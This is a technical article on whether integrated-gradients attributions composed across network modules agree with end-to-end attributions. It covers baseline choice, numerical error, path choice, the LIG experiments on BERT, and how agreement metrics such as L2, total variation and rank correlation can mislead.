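IG on the second module needs its own baseline. If the analyst sets it to some $b$ instead of $H(x')$, the second run attributes the change from $G(b)$ to the output, while the end-to-end run attributes the change from $F(x')$ to the output. Because these are different changes, the two attributions can disagree even when the formula above gives zero.

Let $h_1 = x_1 + 1$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $y = h_1h_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 2. End to end, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 3/2, which are shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The first module is linear apart from the added 1, so composing the steps should be exact.

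It is exact if the hidden baseline is $H(0, 0) = (1, 0)$. Suppose the analyst instead uses $(0, 0)$ for the hidden layer too, since zero is the usual default. IG on the second module then counts a change of 2 in $h_1$, although the input caused a change of only 1. Each hidden node gets half of the output, and the composed shares become 0.5 and 0.5. The total is still 2 because $y$ is zero at both hidden baselines, so even a check on the unnormalised sum would not detect the mistake.

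The remedy is to choose one baseline at the input and run it through the network to get the baseline for every later node. According to Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT does this by feeding in the baseline and recording each hidden unit's activation as its reference value. Suzuki and colleagues apply the same principle in one of their BERT settings, where the MLP's baseline is the output of attention at the start of the line.

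Using an average as the baseline can break this rule without anyone noticing. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean among the common baselines for inputs, and an analyst might extend it to hidden layers by using each layer's mean activation. *Interpretability*, a May 2024 post by Bushnaq, Mendel, Hänni and Heimersheim for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that a layer's mean activation generally differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's mean. Suppose a node squares its input, which is 0 half of the time and 2 the other half. The mean input is 1, whose square is 1, but the mean of the squares is 2. Attributions measured from the mean input therefore explain a change in the node's output from 1, while the next layer's attributions use 2 as the baseline.

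A baseline of zero has the same weakness wherever a function does not map zero to zero, as with the sigmoid, which gives ½ at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting each layer so that a zero input produces a zero output. They "fold in" the biases, treating each one as the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1 in real use. A zero baseline in one layer then produces a zero baseline in the next.

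This makes the baselines consistent but changes what the attribution explains. In the example above, folding in the bias adds a third input, which goes from 0 to 1 along with the other two. The end-to-end shares become 0.25 for $x_1$, 0.5 for $x_2$ and 0.25 for the bias, and the composed shares match them. But $x_2$ now gets a third less credit than it did when the bias stayed on. Apollo Research also asks whether the bias should have a baseline of zero, and says it has no principled way to choose. Carrying the baseline forward determines the baseline for every layer except the first.

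### Numerical error

The two attributions can also disagree because a computer replaces each integral with a sum. Unlike the gap, this numerical error disappears as the number of points grows, and it usually shows up as a failure of completeness.

The size of the error depends heavily on where the gradients are taken. The formula from Sundararajan and colleagues divides the line into equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one. In the quadratic example with 32 steps, the number Suzuki and colleagues typically use, this gives end-to-end attributions of 1.73 and 2.46. They sum to 4.19 instead of 4, an error of nearly 5%. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives a sum of 3.999.

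*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends midpoints for this reason. They take the same amount of computation as endpoints, but their error falls with the square of the number of steps rather than with the number itself. Doubling the steps therefore cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter and the endpoint error to about half.

Normalising hides most of the numerical error in this example. The end-to-end shares with endpoints are 0.413 and 0.587, within 0.004 of the exact values. The gap in the shares is about 20 times that size, and adding steps would not remove it. Before concluding that the split caused a disagreement, an analyst can double the number of steps in every run. If the disagreement stays the same, numerical integration is probably not the cause.

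### Straight lines or carried-forward curves

Since part of the gap comes from using a straight line in the hidden layer, the obvious repair would be to use the carried-forward curve there. Apollo Research argues for the straight line. The argument starts from four requirements on an attribution method:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- The attributions are complete.
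- A variable that the result does not depend on gets zero.
- The attributions of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions.

A hidden layer's values form a vector, which an analyst may describe with any set of perpendicular axes. If the first axis points along the activation vector itself, every other coordinate is zero. Apollo Research's fifth requirement is that the first coordinate then gets all the credit and the others none.

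Carried-forward curves fail this requirement. In the earlier network with $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$, $h_2 = x$ and $y = h_1h_2 + h_2$, the hidden values go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The activation vector points along $h_2$, so $h_2$ should get all the credit, but the carried-forward curve gives $h_1$ a score of −⅔. On a straight line, $h_1$ stays at 0, so $h_2$ gets the full credit of 1.

Apollo Research's proof that only the straight line works rests on a function designed to expose any other path. Let $u_1$ be the distance travelled along the straight line and let $u_2, u_3, \dots$ be the distances off it in the other directions. Apart from a constant, the function is

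$$f(u) = u_1\, e^{-z(u_2^2 + u_3^2 + \cdots)}$$

where $z$ is a positive number. On the straight line, the sideways coordinates stay at zero and get no credit. A path that leaves the line lowers the output on the way out and raises it on the way back. Because $u_1$ is larger on the way back, the rise exceeds the fall, and the sideways coordinates end with positive credit although they begin and end at zero. A path that never reverses direction in any of the original coordinates cannot make their combined credit negative. Averaging over several such paths therefore cannot cancel it, and only the straight line is left.

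The proof's weak point is its first step, which uses a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to conclude that the first four requirements allow only averages over one-directional paths. Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs that never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as its inputs rise. Lundstrom and colleagues show that paths that double back then satisfy the four requirements too. Excluding these paths requires also assuming that no input gets a negative score when the output cannot fall. The straight line is therefore unique only under this extra assumption. The case against carried-forward curves still holds without it, because the example with $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$ violates the coordinate requirement directly.

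Using a new straight line in every layer restarts the movement at each boundary and loses exact composition, as in the quadratic example. Carried-forward curves can keep exact composition, but only if the analyst also multiplies the gradients point by point, as joint flow does. Changing only the curve doesn't help in the quadratic example, because the single node gets all 4 units on either path, so multiplying its credit by each input's separately measured share of $h$ still gives $(2, 2)$.

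A layer's attribution also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the curve that the hidden values follow. In the earlier network with $y = h_1h_2$, the hidden values followed the parabola $h_1 = h_2^2$, and the nodes got ⅔ and ⅓. If the first module made them follow $h_2 = h_1^2$ instead, the scores would swap, even though the later module and the start and end of the hidden values would be the same. This dependence is a defect for someone studying the later module alone, but a trace of an input through that module should include the order in which the hidden values changed.

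### Whether completeness is needed

One commenter on the post rejected the second requirement. They saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, did not think completeness was worth wanting, and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. The reply was that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that numbers without some bound hardly count as attributions. Both sides said they were not very confident.

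The reply is right about normalisation but overstates what completeness does. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so separate scores can still be large if they have opposite signs, like the −⅔ and 5/3 in the network where $h_1$ rises and falls. The objection mostly does not affect path consistency, because plain gradients compose exactly without being complete. An analyst could therefore give up completeness and still check whether the steps agree with the whole, but could no longer read each number as a share of the total.

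### What current methods use

Researchers who look for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task, use both kinds of path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a widely used score called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG blends the input vectors of a real sentence and an altered one in varying proportions and runs each blend through the network, so the hidden values follow the carried-forward curve. Marks and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time, but it blends the outputs of the internal nodes directly, which gives a straight line in the hidden layer.

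*Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2023) compares attention heads across the layers of a protein model. It fixes a single straight line at the input, so every head's score refers to the same change in the input, which is one reason to prefer the curve.

EAP-IG differs from conductance in how it combines gradients with activation changes. For a component $c$ with activation $a_c$, conductance multiplies the gradient at each point on the curve by the change in $a_c$ at that point, while the version of EAP-IG in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) multiplies the average gradient along the curve by the total change in $a_c$. In the quadratic example, EAP-IG gives the hidden node $h$ a score of 2 × 5/3 = 10/3, ignoring the sign convention, even though $h$ is the only node and the output changes by 4. So EAP-IG follows the curve but does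 not satisfy completeness, which matters less for ranking components than for dividing credit among them.

The choice of path affects results in practice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends at the inputs and one that blends separately in each layer. The version that blends at the inputs scored higher in nine of eleven comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. Some differences were tiny (1.85 against 1.82) and others large (3.20 against 2.07). The benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits, so the scores don't show which version composes better.

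Bushnaq and colleagues use straight lines from zero between neighbouring layers. They want to measure how strongly each pair of features interacts and then group the features into modules, so they don't need to multiply attributions along long routes. They also average each link over a dataset by taking the root mean square of its attributions. This prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but it removes the signs, and Apollo Research notes that the averaged links are no longer complete, meaning that they no longer add up to the change being attributed. There is therefore no reason to expect their product along a path to match an end-to-end attribution.

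## Testing one Transformer layer: attention and MLP against the whole layer

In June 2026, Suzuki and colleagues measured the consistency gap inside BERT, one layer at a time. Their method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG), splits each layer at the outputs of its attention heads. For a chosen token, which they call the target, it uses IG in three places:

- The attention run goes from the token vectors entering the layer to each head's output at the target's position.
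- The MLP run goes from those head outputs to the target's vector at the next layer.
- The whole-layer run goes from the token vectors entering the layer directly to the target's vector at the next layer.

The attention and MLP runs together give the composed attribution, and the whole-layer run gives the end-to-end attribution. The MLP run covers everything after the heads, including layer normalisation, but holds the skip-connection vector fixed.

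The method requires a lot of computation. For a 20-token sentence, each layer needs 240 attention runs (one per head and target), 20 MLP runs and 20 whole-layer runs. That makes 3,360 runs over BERT's twelve layers. At 32 steps per run, a single choice of baselines takes about 107,000 gradient calculations. Suzuki and colleagues say they tested only the base version of BERT for this reason.

### From vectors to shares

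Every target in these runs is a vector, with 64 numbers for a head's output and 768 for a token. IG needs a single number, so LIG uses the distance that the vector has moved from its starting value:

$$D(\alpha) = \lVert v(\alpha) - v(0) \rVert_2$$

Here $v(\alpha)$ is the target vector when the inputs are at point $\alpha$ on their line. The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $D$ starts at zero, and the contributions add up to its final value by completeness.

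Suppose the target has two coordinates. One token raises the first coordinate steadily from 0 to 3, and another raises the second from 0 to 4, so the distance moved rises from 0 to 5. Its gradient is 3/5 for the first coordinate and 4/5 for the second at every point on the line. IG credits the tokens with 9/5 and 16/5, or shares of 0.36 and 0.64.

LIG converts all three sets of attributions to shares. Let $p_{ijh}$ be the share of token $i$ in head $h$'s output at position $j$, and let $q_{hj}$ be the share of head $h$ in the next-layer vector at that position. The composed share adds up the routes through the twelve heads:

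$$\hat{c}_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} p_{ijh}\, q_{hj}$$

The whole-layer run gives the end-to-end share $c_{ij}$. LIG scores the disagreement for target $j$ as the straight-line distance between the two lists of shares:

$$d_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(c_{ij} - \hat{c}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

In the earlier quadratic example, the end-to-end shares were 0.417 and 0.583 and the composed shares were both 0.5, so the distance was 0.118. Whether a distance is large depends on the number of tokens and how concentrated their shares are.

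Reducing a head's output to one number discards its direction, which can make the composed shares differ from the end-to-end shares even when both modules are linear. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates, $x_1$ raises the first by 1 and $x_2$ raises the second by 1. Each token gets half of the credit for the distance the output moves. If the next module uses only the first coordinate, $x_1$ is responsible for the whole result, so the end-to-end shares are 1 and 0. But the only head gets all the credit in the second step, so the composed shares are 0.5 and 0.5. The Euclidean distance between the two pairs of shares is 0.71.

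Some of LIG's reported distance may therefore come from scalarisation. Treating every coordinate of every head as its own node would avoid this, but would require 64 times as many attention runs. Bushnaq and colleagues do something similar in their work on features, where each target is a single feature in the next layer and needs no further reduction.

### The choice of baselines

Each of the three runs needs a baseline. The simplest baseline for the attention and whole-layer runs is zero, so every token vector starts at zero and grows to its real value.

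The other choice, which Suzuki and colleagues call ITB, starts every token as a copy of the target token:

$$z_k(\alpha; j) = z_j + \alpha\,(z_k - z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the target's vector and $z_k$ is the vector of any token in the sentence. At the start of the line, all the tokens are identical. A head's output is a weighted average of their value vectors, so it equals the target's own value vector whatever the weights are. The head would give the same output if the target attended only to itself. ITB therefore measures what the other tokens add to that.

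The target's vector doesn't change along this line, because $z_j - z_j = 0$. IG multiplies by the change in the input, so with this baseline the target's contribution to its own new vector (the self term) is always zero, whether or not the token's own content matters.

Suzuki and colleagues offer two ways to restore the self term. The first, mapRatio, multiplies the other tokens' total contribution by $\alpha_{jj}/(1-\alpha_{jj})$, where $\alpha_{jj}$ is the target's attention weight on itself. If that weight is 0.2 and the other tokens contribute 10, the self term is 2.5. LIG then scales everything down so that the total is 10 again, which leaves 8 for the other tokens and 2 for the target. The target's share therefore equals its attention weight. The second, zeroRatio, does the same but takes the proportion from attributions with a zero baseline.

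Both repairs restore the total, but neither measures the self term along the ITB line. A repaired attribution combines two measurements that have different starting points, so it no longer explains one well-defined change.

The MLP run can start all the head outputs either at zero or at the values they have at the beginning of the ITB line. The second option, labelled ATTITBa=0, is the inherited baseline that the theory recommends. Suzuki and colleagues rule out an independent ITB baseline for the MLP because it would again make the self term zero, and the MLP handles each position separately, so no other tokens could receive the credit.

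### Distances on 1,700 sentences

The test used 1,700 sentences from the development set of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked grammatical structure. Suzuki and colleagues averaged the distance over all the sentences, layers and target tokens for which they could compute it. They typically used 32 integration steps. For each whole-layer baseline, they report the three combinations of attention and MLP baselines with the smallest average distance.

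| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | MLP baseline | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ITB with zeroRatio | Zero | 0.769 |
| Zero | ITB with zeroRatio | Inherited from ITB | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| ITB | ITB | Zero | 0.214 |
| ITB | ITB | Inherited from ITB | 0.214 |
| ITB | ITB with zeroRatio | Zero | 0.239 |
| ITB with zeroRatio | ITB with zeroRatio | Zero | 0.784 |
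| ITB with zeroRatio | ITB with zeroRatio | Inherited from ITB | 0.784 |
| ITB with zeroRatio | Zero | Zero | 0.791 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines, because changing that baseline changes both the reference and the scale of the distances. The table therefore doesn't establish that chaining works well with ITB and badly with zero. For example, one composed attribution, with the zeroRatio repair for attention and zero for the MLP, appears under all three whole-layer baselines. Its composed shares are the same each time, but its distance is 0.769, 0.239 or 0.784 depending on the reference.

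These figures also give a minimum distance between the references. If a list of shares is 0.769 from one reference and 0.239 from another, the two references must be at least 0.53 apart. The same holds for the averages if they cover the same tokens. So the two end-to-end attributions of the same BERT layers differ from each other much more than the best composed attribution differs from the ITB reference.

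The self term accounts for much of this. The ITB reference and its repaired version come from the same whole-layer run and differ only in the self term and the rescaling that follows. By the same reasoning, they are at least 0.545 apart on average. If no share is negative, the repaired self share must average at least 0.385. On the composed side, the same repair gives an average self share of no more than 0.239, because the ITB reference has a self share of zero and the difference in one entry can't exceed the whole distance. The whole-layer run therefore gives a token considerably more credit for its own next vector than the composed side does, probably because the composed side leaves out the skip connection.

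With unrepaired ITB, the self share is zero on both sides, so the two attributions automatically agree on that entry. The distance of 0.214 measures only how well they agree about the other tokens. This is still useful for finding which other words influenced a given word, but it doesn't support a map that also tracks how much of a word's own content survives the layer.

### Why the inherited baseline made little difference

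The inherited baseline has stronger theoretical support, and Cui and Fan (2026) argue independently in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* for carrying the input's baseline forward. They point out that an arbitrary hidden baseline may not correspond to any identifiable input. They criticise ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, for implicitly comparing a hidden layer with all zeros, when nobody can say which image would produce those zeros.

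The same objection applies to starting BERT's head outputs at zero. Yet in the LIG experiments, switching between zero and the inherited baseline changed the average distance by at most about 0.001. Changing the attention baseline had a larger effect. With ITB for the whole layer, adding the zeroRatio repair to the attention run raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.239. With the other whole-layer baselines, switching the attention run from repaired ITB to zero raised the distance by 0.007 or 0.008.

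Only the two comparisons in which the whole-layer run also starts from ITB are a fair test of inheritance. In both, the distances are equal to three decimal places. When the whole-layer run starts from zero, an MLP baseline inherited from ITB doesn't match it, so there is no reason to expect an improvement.

The composition formula suggests why, since the MLP run affects the result only through the twelve head shares $q_{hj}$, which serve as weights in an average. If every head divided its credit among the tokens in the same way, changing those weights would have no effect. If one head gives a token a share of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) changes the token's composed share only from 0.55 to 0.57. The MLP baseline could therefore change the credit of individual heads substantially while changing the credit of the tokens only slightly.

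Suzuki and colleagues link the small difference to normalisation, since they convert the MLP run to shares and so use only its proportions. Averaging can also hide an effect, because the inherited baseline may reduce the distance for some tokens and increase it for others. Even for a single token, two different composed attributions can be equally far from the reference. Comparing the two composed attributions directly would settle whether the MLP baseline matters so little, but the published distances are all measured from the whole-layer run.

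Cui and Fan tested whether, in two vision models, the attributions from a chosen layer add up to the change in the output. That checks completeness within one run but doesn't test composition, so their experiments don't settle the matter either.

For now, the reason to prefer the inherited baseline is the theoretical argument. The LIG results don't show that it makes agreement better or worse.

### Problems with starting from zero

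A zero baseline also causes a numerical problem with layer normalisation. Normalisation divides a vector by its spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. As an input grows from zero, the output jumps nearly to its final value at the very start of the line and then barely changes, so evenly spaced steps miss almost all of the change.

*LibraGrad* (2024) proves this for normalisation on its own. Normalisation adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, IG with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps also approaches zero, even though the output has changed. Standard BERT code uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. With that value and an input whose standard deviation is 1, 32 steps recover only about a billionth of the change.

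A full BERT layer is less extreme because its attention block has biases, so the vector entering normalisation is not exactly zero at the start of the line. The change can still be concentrated in an early stretch, where 32 steps provide few samples. Suzuki and colleagues don't report whether the attributions add up to the total change, and converting them to shares would hide a shortfall.

The problem mainly affects the whole-layer run that starts from zero. In the MLP run, the skip connection keeps its real vector, so the input to the normalisation is not close to zero even when the head outputs are. In an ITB run, every token starts as a real token vector. Numerical error could therefore account for part of the 0.769 without affecting the 0.214 in the same way. Rerunning the test on a few hundred sentences with many more steps would show how much of the 0.769 is numerical error.

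A zero vector may not represent "no information" to a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that it doesn't for models that predict text from left to right, because they never learned during training to treat a zero vector as a missing word. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked words, so it has a vector that represents a missing word, which the paper uses as the baseline. BERT was also trained on masked words, and Lu and colleagues used its mask vector as a baseline. None of the nine settings in the LIG table uses a mask vector, although an analyst could feed a masked sentence into BERT and use the vectors that reach each layer as that layer's baseline.

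ITB is closer to real data because each token starts with a vector the model has produced. But a sentence made of identical copies of one token, all with the same position information, is also unlike normal text. More generally, Suzuki and colleagues list as a limitation that a straight line between two states can pass through vectors the model would never encounter in use.

### Missing comparisons

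Suzuki and colleagues report only the best three of the many settings they tried for each whole-layer baseline, which leaves out the cases where chaining failed most. The small differences within each group may also make the baseline seem to matter less than it does, since a poor choice could have produced a much larger distance.

The results include no random or uniform attribution for comparison. Giving every token an equal share would also produce some average distance from the whole-layer run, and 0.214 is impressive only if it is well below that. Where the distance was 0.77 or 0.78, chaining may have done no better than equal shares.

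The averages come without any measure of spread. At 20 tokens a sentence, 1,700 sentences and twelve layers would give about 400,000 distances. An average of 0.214 could mean that nearly all are close to 0.2, or that most are small and a minority are very large. An analyst needs to know which is the case before trusting a particular map.

Averages for each layer would also help. Suzuki and colleagues plot whole-layer attributions with a zero baseline for a sentence that begins "The firm's drop in net". In the earliest layer, each token draws mainly on itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the opening words draw more on "a decline of 19%" later in the sentence, and from layer 9 to layer 11 the contributions spread more evenly. If most sentences follow this pattern, two attributions in the late layers could be close simply because both are nearly uniform. In an average over all layers,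 good agreement there could then offset poor agreement earlier. Suzuki and colleagues describe the pattern as a qualitative reading of a single example and haven't measured it. The pattern comes from the whole-layer runs alone, so it doesn't depend on the chaining.

The target in every run is a vector inside the network, not a prediction. A token can move the next-layer vector a long way in a direction that later layers don't use, and LIG will still give it a large share of the attribution. The experiments also cover only one layer at a time, so the distances don't show whether errors would cancel or accumulate over twelve.

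BERT-base is a small encoder from 2018. Suzuki and colleagues name large language models as future work, and no replication or test on a larger model seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Related methods

Layer-by-layer IG, which Bushnaq and colleagues used in 2024, and token maps that include the MLP both predate LIG. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) added the MLP to maps of how tokens influence one another, partly with IG. It notes that the MLP holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT, but most earlier maps ignored it. LIG adds the comparison between the chained steps and the whole layer.

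CA-LIG, from *Explainable AI* (2026), is one of two other methods from that year with similar names. It computes IG in each Transformer block and combines the results with gradients of the attention weights to map which tokens support or oppose a classification. Suzuki and colleagues' results don't carry over to CA-LIG, because including attention gradients changes what the scores measure.

*IG-Lens* (2026) measures how much each layer of a text-generating model changed the probability of a chosen next word. To get a probability at an intermediate layer, it applies the model's final normalisation and output step directly to the hidden vector there. It then runs IG along a straight line from one layer's vector to the next. If the probability is 0.01 at the baseline, 0.20 after one chosen layer, 0.15 after the next and 0.70 at the end, the contributions are 0.19, −0.05 and 0.55. They add up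 to 0.69, the total change, because each contribution is the difference between two neighbouring values.

This sum is exact for any network because IG-Lens adds consecutive changes and never multiplies one module's attribution by another's. IG-Lens doesn't trace a layer's contribution back to the input tokens, because all the mixing between tokens has already happened by the time it measures the hidden vectors.

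## How agreement is scored, and what normalising hides

Suzuki and colleagues scored each pair of share lists by L2 distance. An average of 0.214 or 0.769 means little unless the reader knows which differences between the lists change the score. Several other scores are common, and two lists can be close by one score and far apart by another.

### One disagreement, several scores

Suppose three inputs have end-to-end shares $c = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and composed shares $\hat c = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Chaining has moved a tenth of the total credit from the first input to the third.

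The L2 distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |c_i - \hat c_i|$$

The total variation here is 0.10, the fraction of the credit that would have to move to turn one list into the other. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) expresses the same quantity as a similarity by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each input. This gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is 1 minus the total variation.

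Relative error divides each difference by the end-to-end share. The errors are 17% for the first input, 0% for the second and 100% for the third, although the first and third are off by the same amount. The score is undefined when the end-to-end share is zero, as the target's own share always is with the ITB baseline.

Cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors and measures the angle between them:

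$$\cos(c, \hat c) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\hat c_i}{\lVert c\rVert_2\,\lVert \hat c\rVert_2}$$

The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.98. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change this score, so it doesn't measure overall size. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean, and gives 0.997.

Rank correlation is 1, because both lists put the inputs in the same order. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of inputs that the two lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. With few inputs, these scores change in large steps. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), which compares networks' internal representations, gives the step for Spearman's version as $12/(m(m^2-1))$ for $m$ ranked items, which is 0.5 for three inputs.

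Top-k overlap compares only the sets of inputs with the $k$ largest attributions. One version divides the number of shared inputs by $k$, and another, the Jaccard index, divides it by the number of inputs in either set.

Two more pairs show how far the scores can diverge. The near tie is between (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) and (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), and the pair in the last column is (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.36, 0.34, 0.30).

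| Score | First pair | Near tie | Same order, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.141 | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Largest relative error | 100% | 6% | 650% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the near tie, the lists differ by 2% of the credit, but the top input changes. In the last column, one list gives nearly all the credit to the first input and the other splits it almost evenly, yet the rank correlation is perfect. A composed attribution gives an amount of credit for each input, so total variation or L2 suits a path-consistency check better than a rank score. Rank and overlap scores make sense when the map is used only to pick out the most important inputs.

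### Evidence that the choice matters

Researchers have mostly studied these scores by comparing different attribution methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen such methods disagree. Of the 25, 24 said that raw values from different methods weren't directly comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build six scores, which use the size of an attribution only to rank it.

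The six scores can differ considerably. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from each method on a classifier of news articles. Rank agreement, which requires a word to hold the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement, which requires only that the word appear in both lists, reached 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input.

The choice of $k$ also affects the score. One of their datasets had seven features, and they compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71. Feature agreement was one of the two scores that were somewhat higher on this dataset, at least partly because $k$ was so close to the number of features.

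Both routes in a path-consistency check use the same method to explain the same change, so their attributions should match in size. The data scientists' objection to raw values therefore doesn't apply.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured Kendall correlations on DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The average correlation between IG and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.05 to 0.22 across five datasets. They argued that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by rank correlation with other methods. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argued that rank correlation itself is responsible for part of the disagreement. In their invented example, two methods give nearly all the credit in a film review to the word "great" but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is −0.43, while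 Pearson's is 0.99. When the scores are converted to shares, the L2 distance between the two lists is only 0.085.

Jukić and colleagues found the same direction of difference on real models. They compared IG with a related method, Grad-SHAP, on film reviews. Kendall's correlation was 0.68 and Pearson's was 0.94 in a recurrent network, compared with 0.29 and 0.55 in DistilBERT. They take the higher Pearson figures as the better estimate of agreement, but this doesn't follow from their being higher, because the two measures have different scales. For two normally distributed quantities, a Pearson correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.37. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave them similar results.

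Pearson correlation and cosine can also be high when two routes agree on only one large entry, which matters in a Transformer layer. Suppose that both routes give a token 0.8 of the credit for its own next vector, and each spreads the other 0.2 over ten other tokens, with none in common. The cosine is 0.99, even though the routes agree only on the token itself. Scoring the other tokens separately would reveal the disagreement.

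SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features, filling in the missing ones with values from sample data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it five times on the same models and inputs, with a new sample of 100 background rows each time. On a credit-scoring dataset with ten features, the L2 distance between runs exceeded a randomised threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. But the top-three features differed by more than their threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method.

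That contrast is partly due to the thresholds. The L2 threshold comes from two random divisions of a fixed total of 0.4, and for ten features their formula puts it at about 0.125. The threshold for the top three comes from mildly shuffled copies of one ranking and is about 0.3, but replacing just one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5. A run therefore had to change much more to fail the L2 test than to fail the top-three test. A count that needs no threshold still supports their main point. For one neural network on this dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. *MCIR* (2026) sensibly reports disagreement over the full ranking and over the top $k$ separately.

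### What counts as a large distance

If no share is negative, the L2 distance between two lists ranges from 0 to √2, about 1.41. It reaches the maximum only when all the credit in each list goes to a single token and that token differs between the lists. Two lists in which the credit is spread over many tokens can't be far apart, whatever the reason for the spread.

Some reference points for a sentence of 30 tokens make this concrete. (The sentence that Suzuki and colleagues plot has 30 when split at spaces.)

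| First list | Second list | L2 distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | All on another token | 1.41 | 1 |
| All on one token | Equal shares | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 on one token, the rest equal | Equal shares | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Equal shares of the first 15 tokens | Equal shares of the last 15 tokens | 0.37 | 1 |
| Equal shares of the first 15 tokens | Equal shares of all 30 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

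In the fourth row the lists have no token in common, yet their L2 distance is less than half that in the third.

Because the differences between two lists of shares sum to zero, total variation is always at least the L2 distance divided by √2. The average LIG distance of 0.214 in L2 therefore means that chaining put at least 15% of the credit on the wrong tokens on average, if we take the whole-layer run as correct. In 30-token sentences it could be as much as 59%, if the errors were small and spread over the whole sentence. For the LIG distance of 0.769, the minimum is 54%.

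Hwang and colleagues' formula gives another reference point, the typical distance between two unrelated lists. For $n$ tokens with equal expected shares, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - Y\rVert_2^2 = \frac{2}{\kappa + 1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent random lists of shares and a smaller $\kappa$ concentrates the credit on fewer tokens. Setting $\kappa = n$ makes every possible list equally likely. For 30 tokens, the root of the expected value is then 0.25, not far above 0.214. With $\kappa = 10$, which roughly matched the SHAP values in Hwang and colleagues' data, it is 0.42. Suzuki and colleagues don't report how concentrated their shares are, and neither figure is a measured chance level for BERT. But 0.214 could represent good agreement or almost none.

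The third row of the table shows one way to get a distance close to 0.77. If the whole-layer run gave a token 0.8 of the credit for its own next vector and chaining gave every token an equal share, the distance would be 0.78. Many other combinations would produce the same number.

### What dividing by the total removes

Both lists in an LIG comparison sum to 1. For the composed list, this follows from the definitions:

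$$\sum_i \hat c_i = \sum_j q_j \sum_i p_{ij} = \sum_j q_j = 1$$

Replacing every head's shares with random numbers that sum to 1 would still give a composed total of 1, so equal totals are no evidence that the two routes agree. Suzuki and colleagues compare this fixed total to the conservation rule in methods that pass credit back through a network without losing any.

Normalising also hides errors in overall size. Suppose that the end-to-end attributions are 6, 3 and 1, for a total change of 10, and the composed ones are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, for a total of 5. Their shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the same as in the first pair, so the L2 distance is again 0.141. The score doesn't show that the composed attributions account for only half of the change. A misplaced hidden baseline or too few integration steps could cause such a loss.

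The unnormalised gap, which is the difference between the raw attributions (here 3.5, 1.5 and 0), does show the loss. But it has the units of the output, so a gap of 1 is trivial in a layer where the vector moves by 100 and serious in one where it moves by 2. Reporting the ratio of the two totals (here 0.5) beside the normalised distance would show the loss without that problem.

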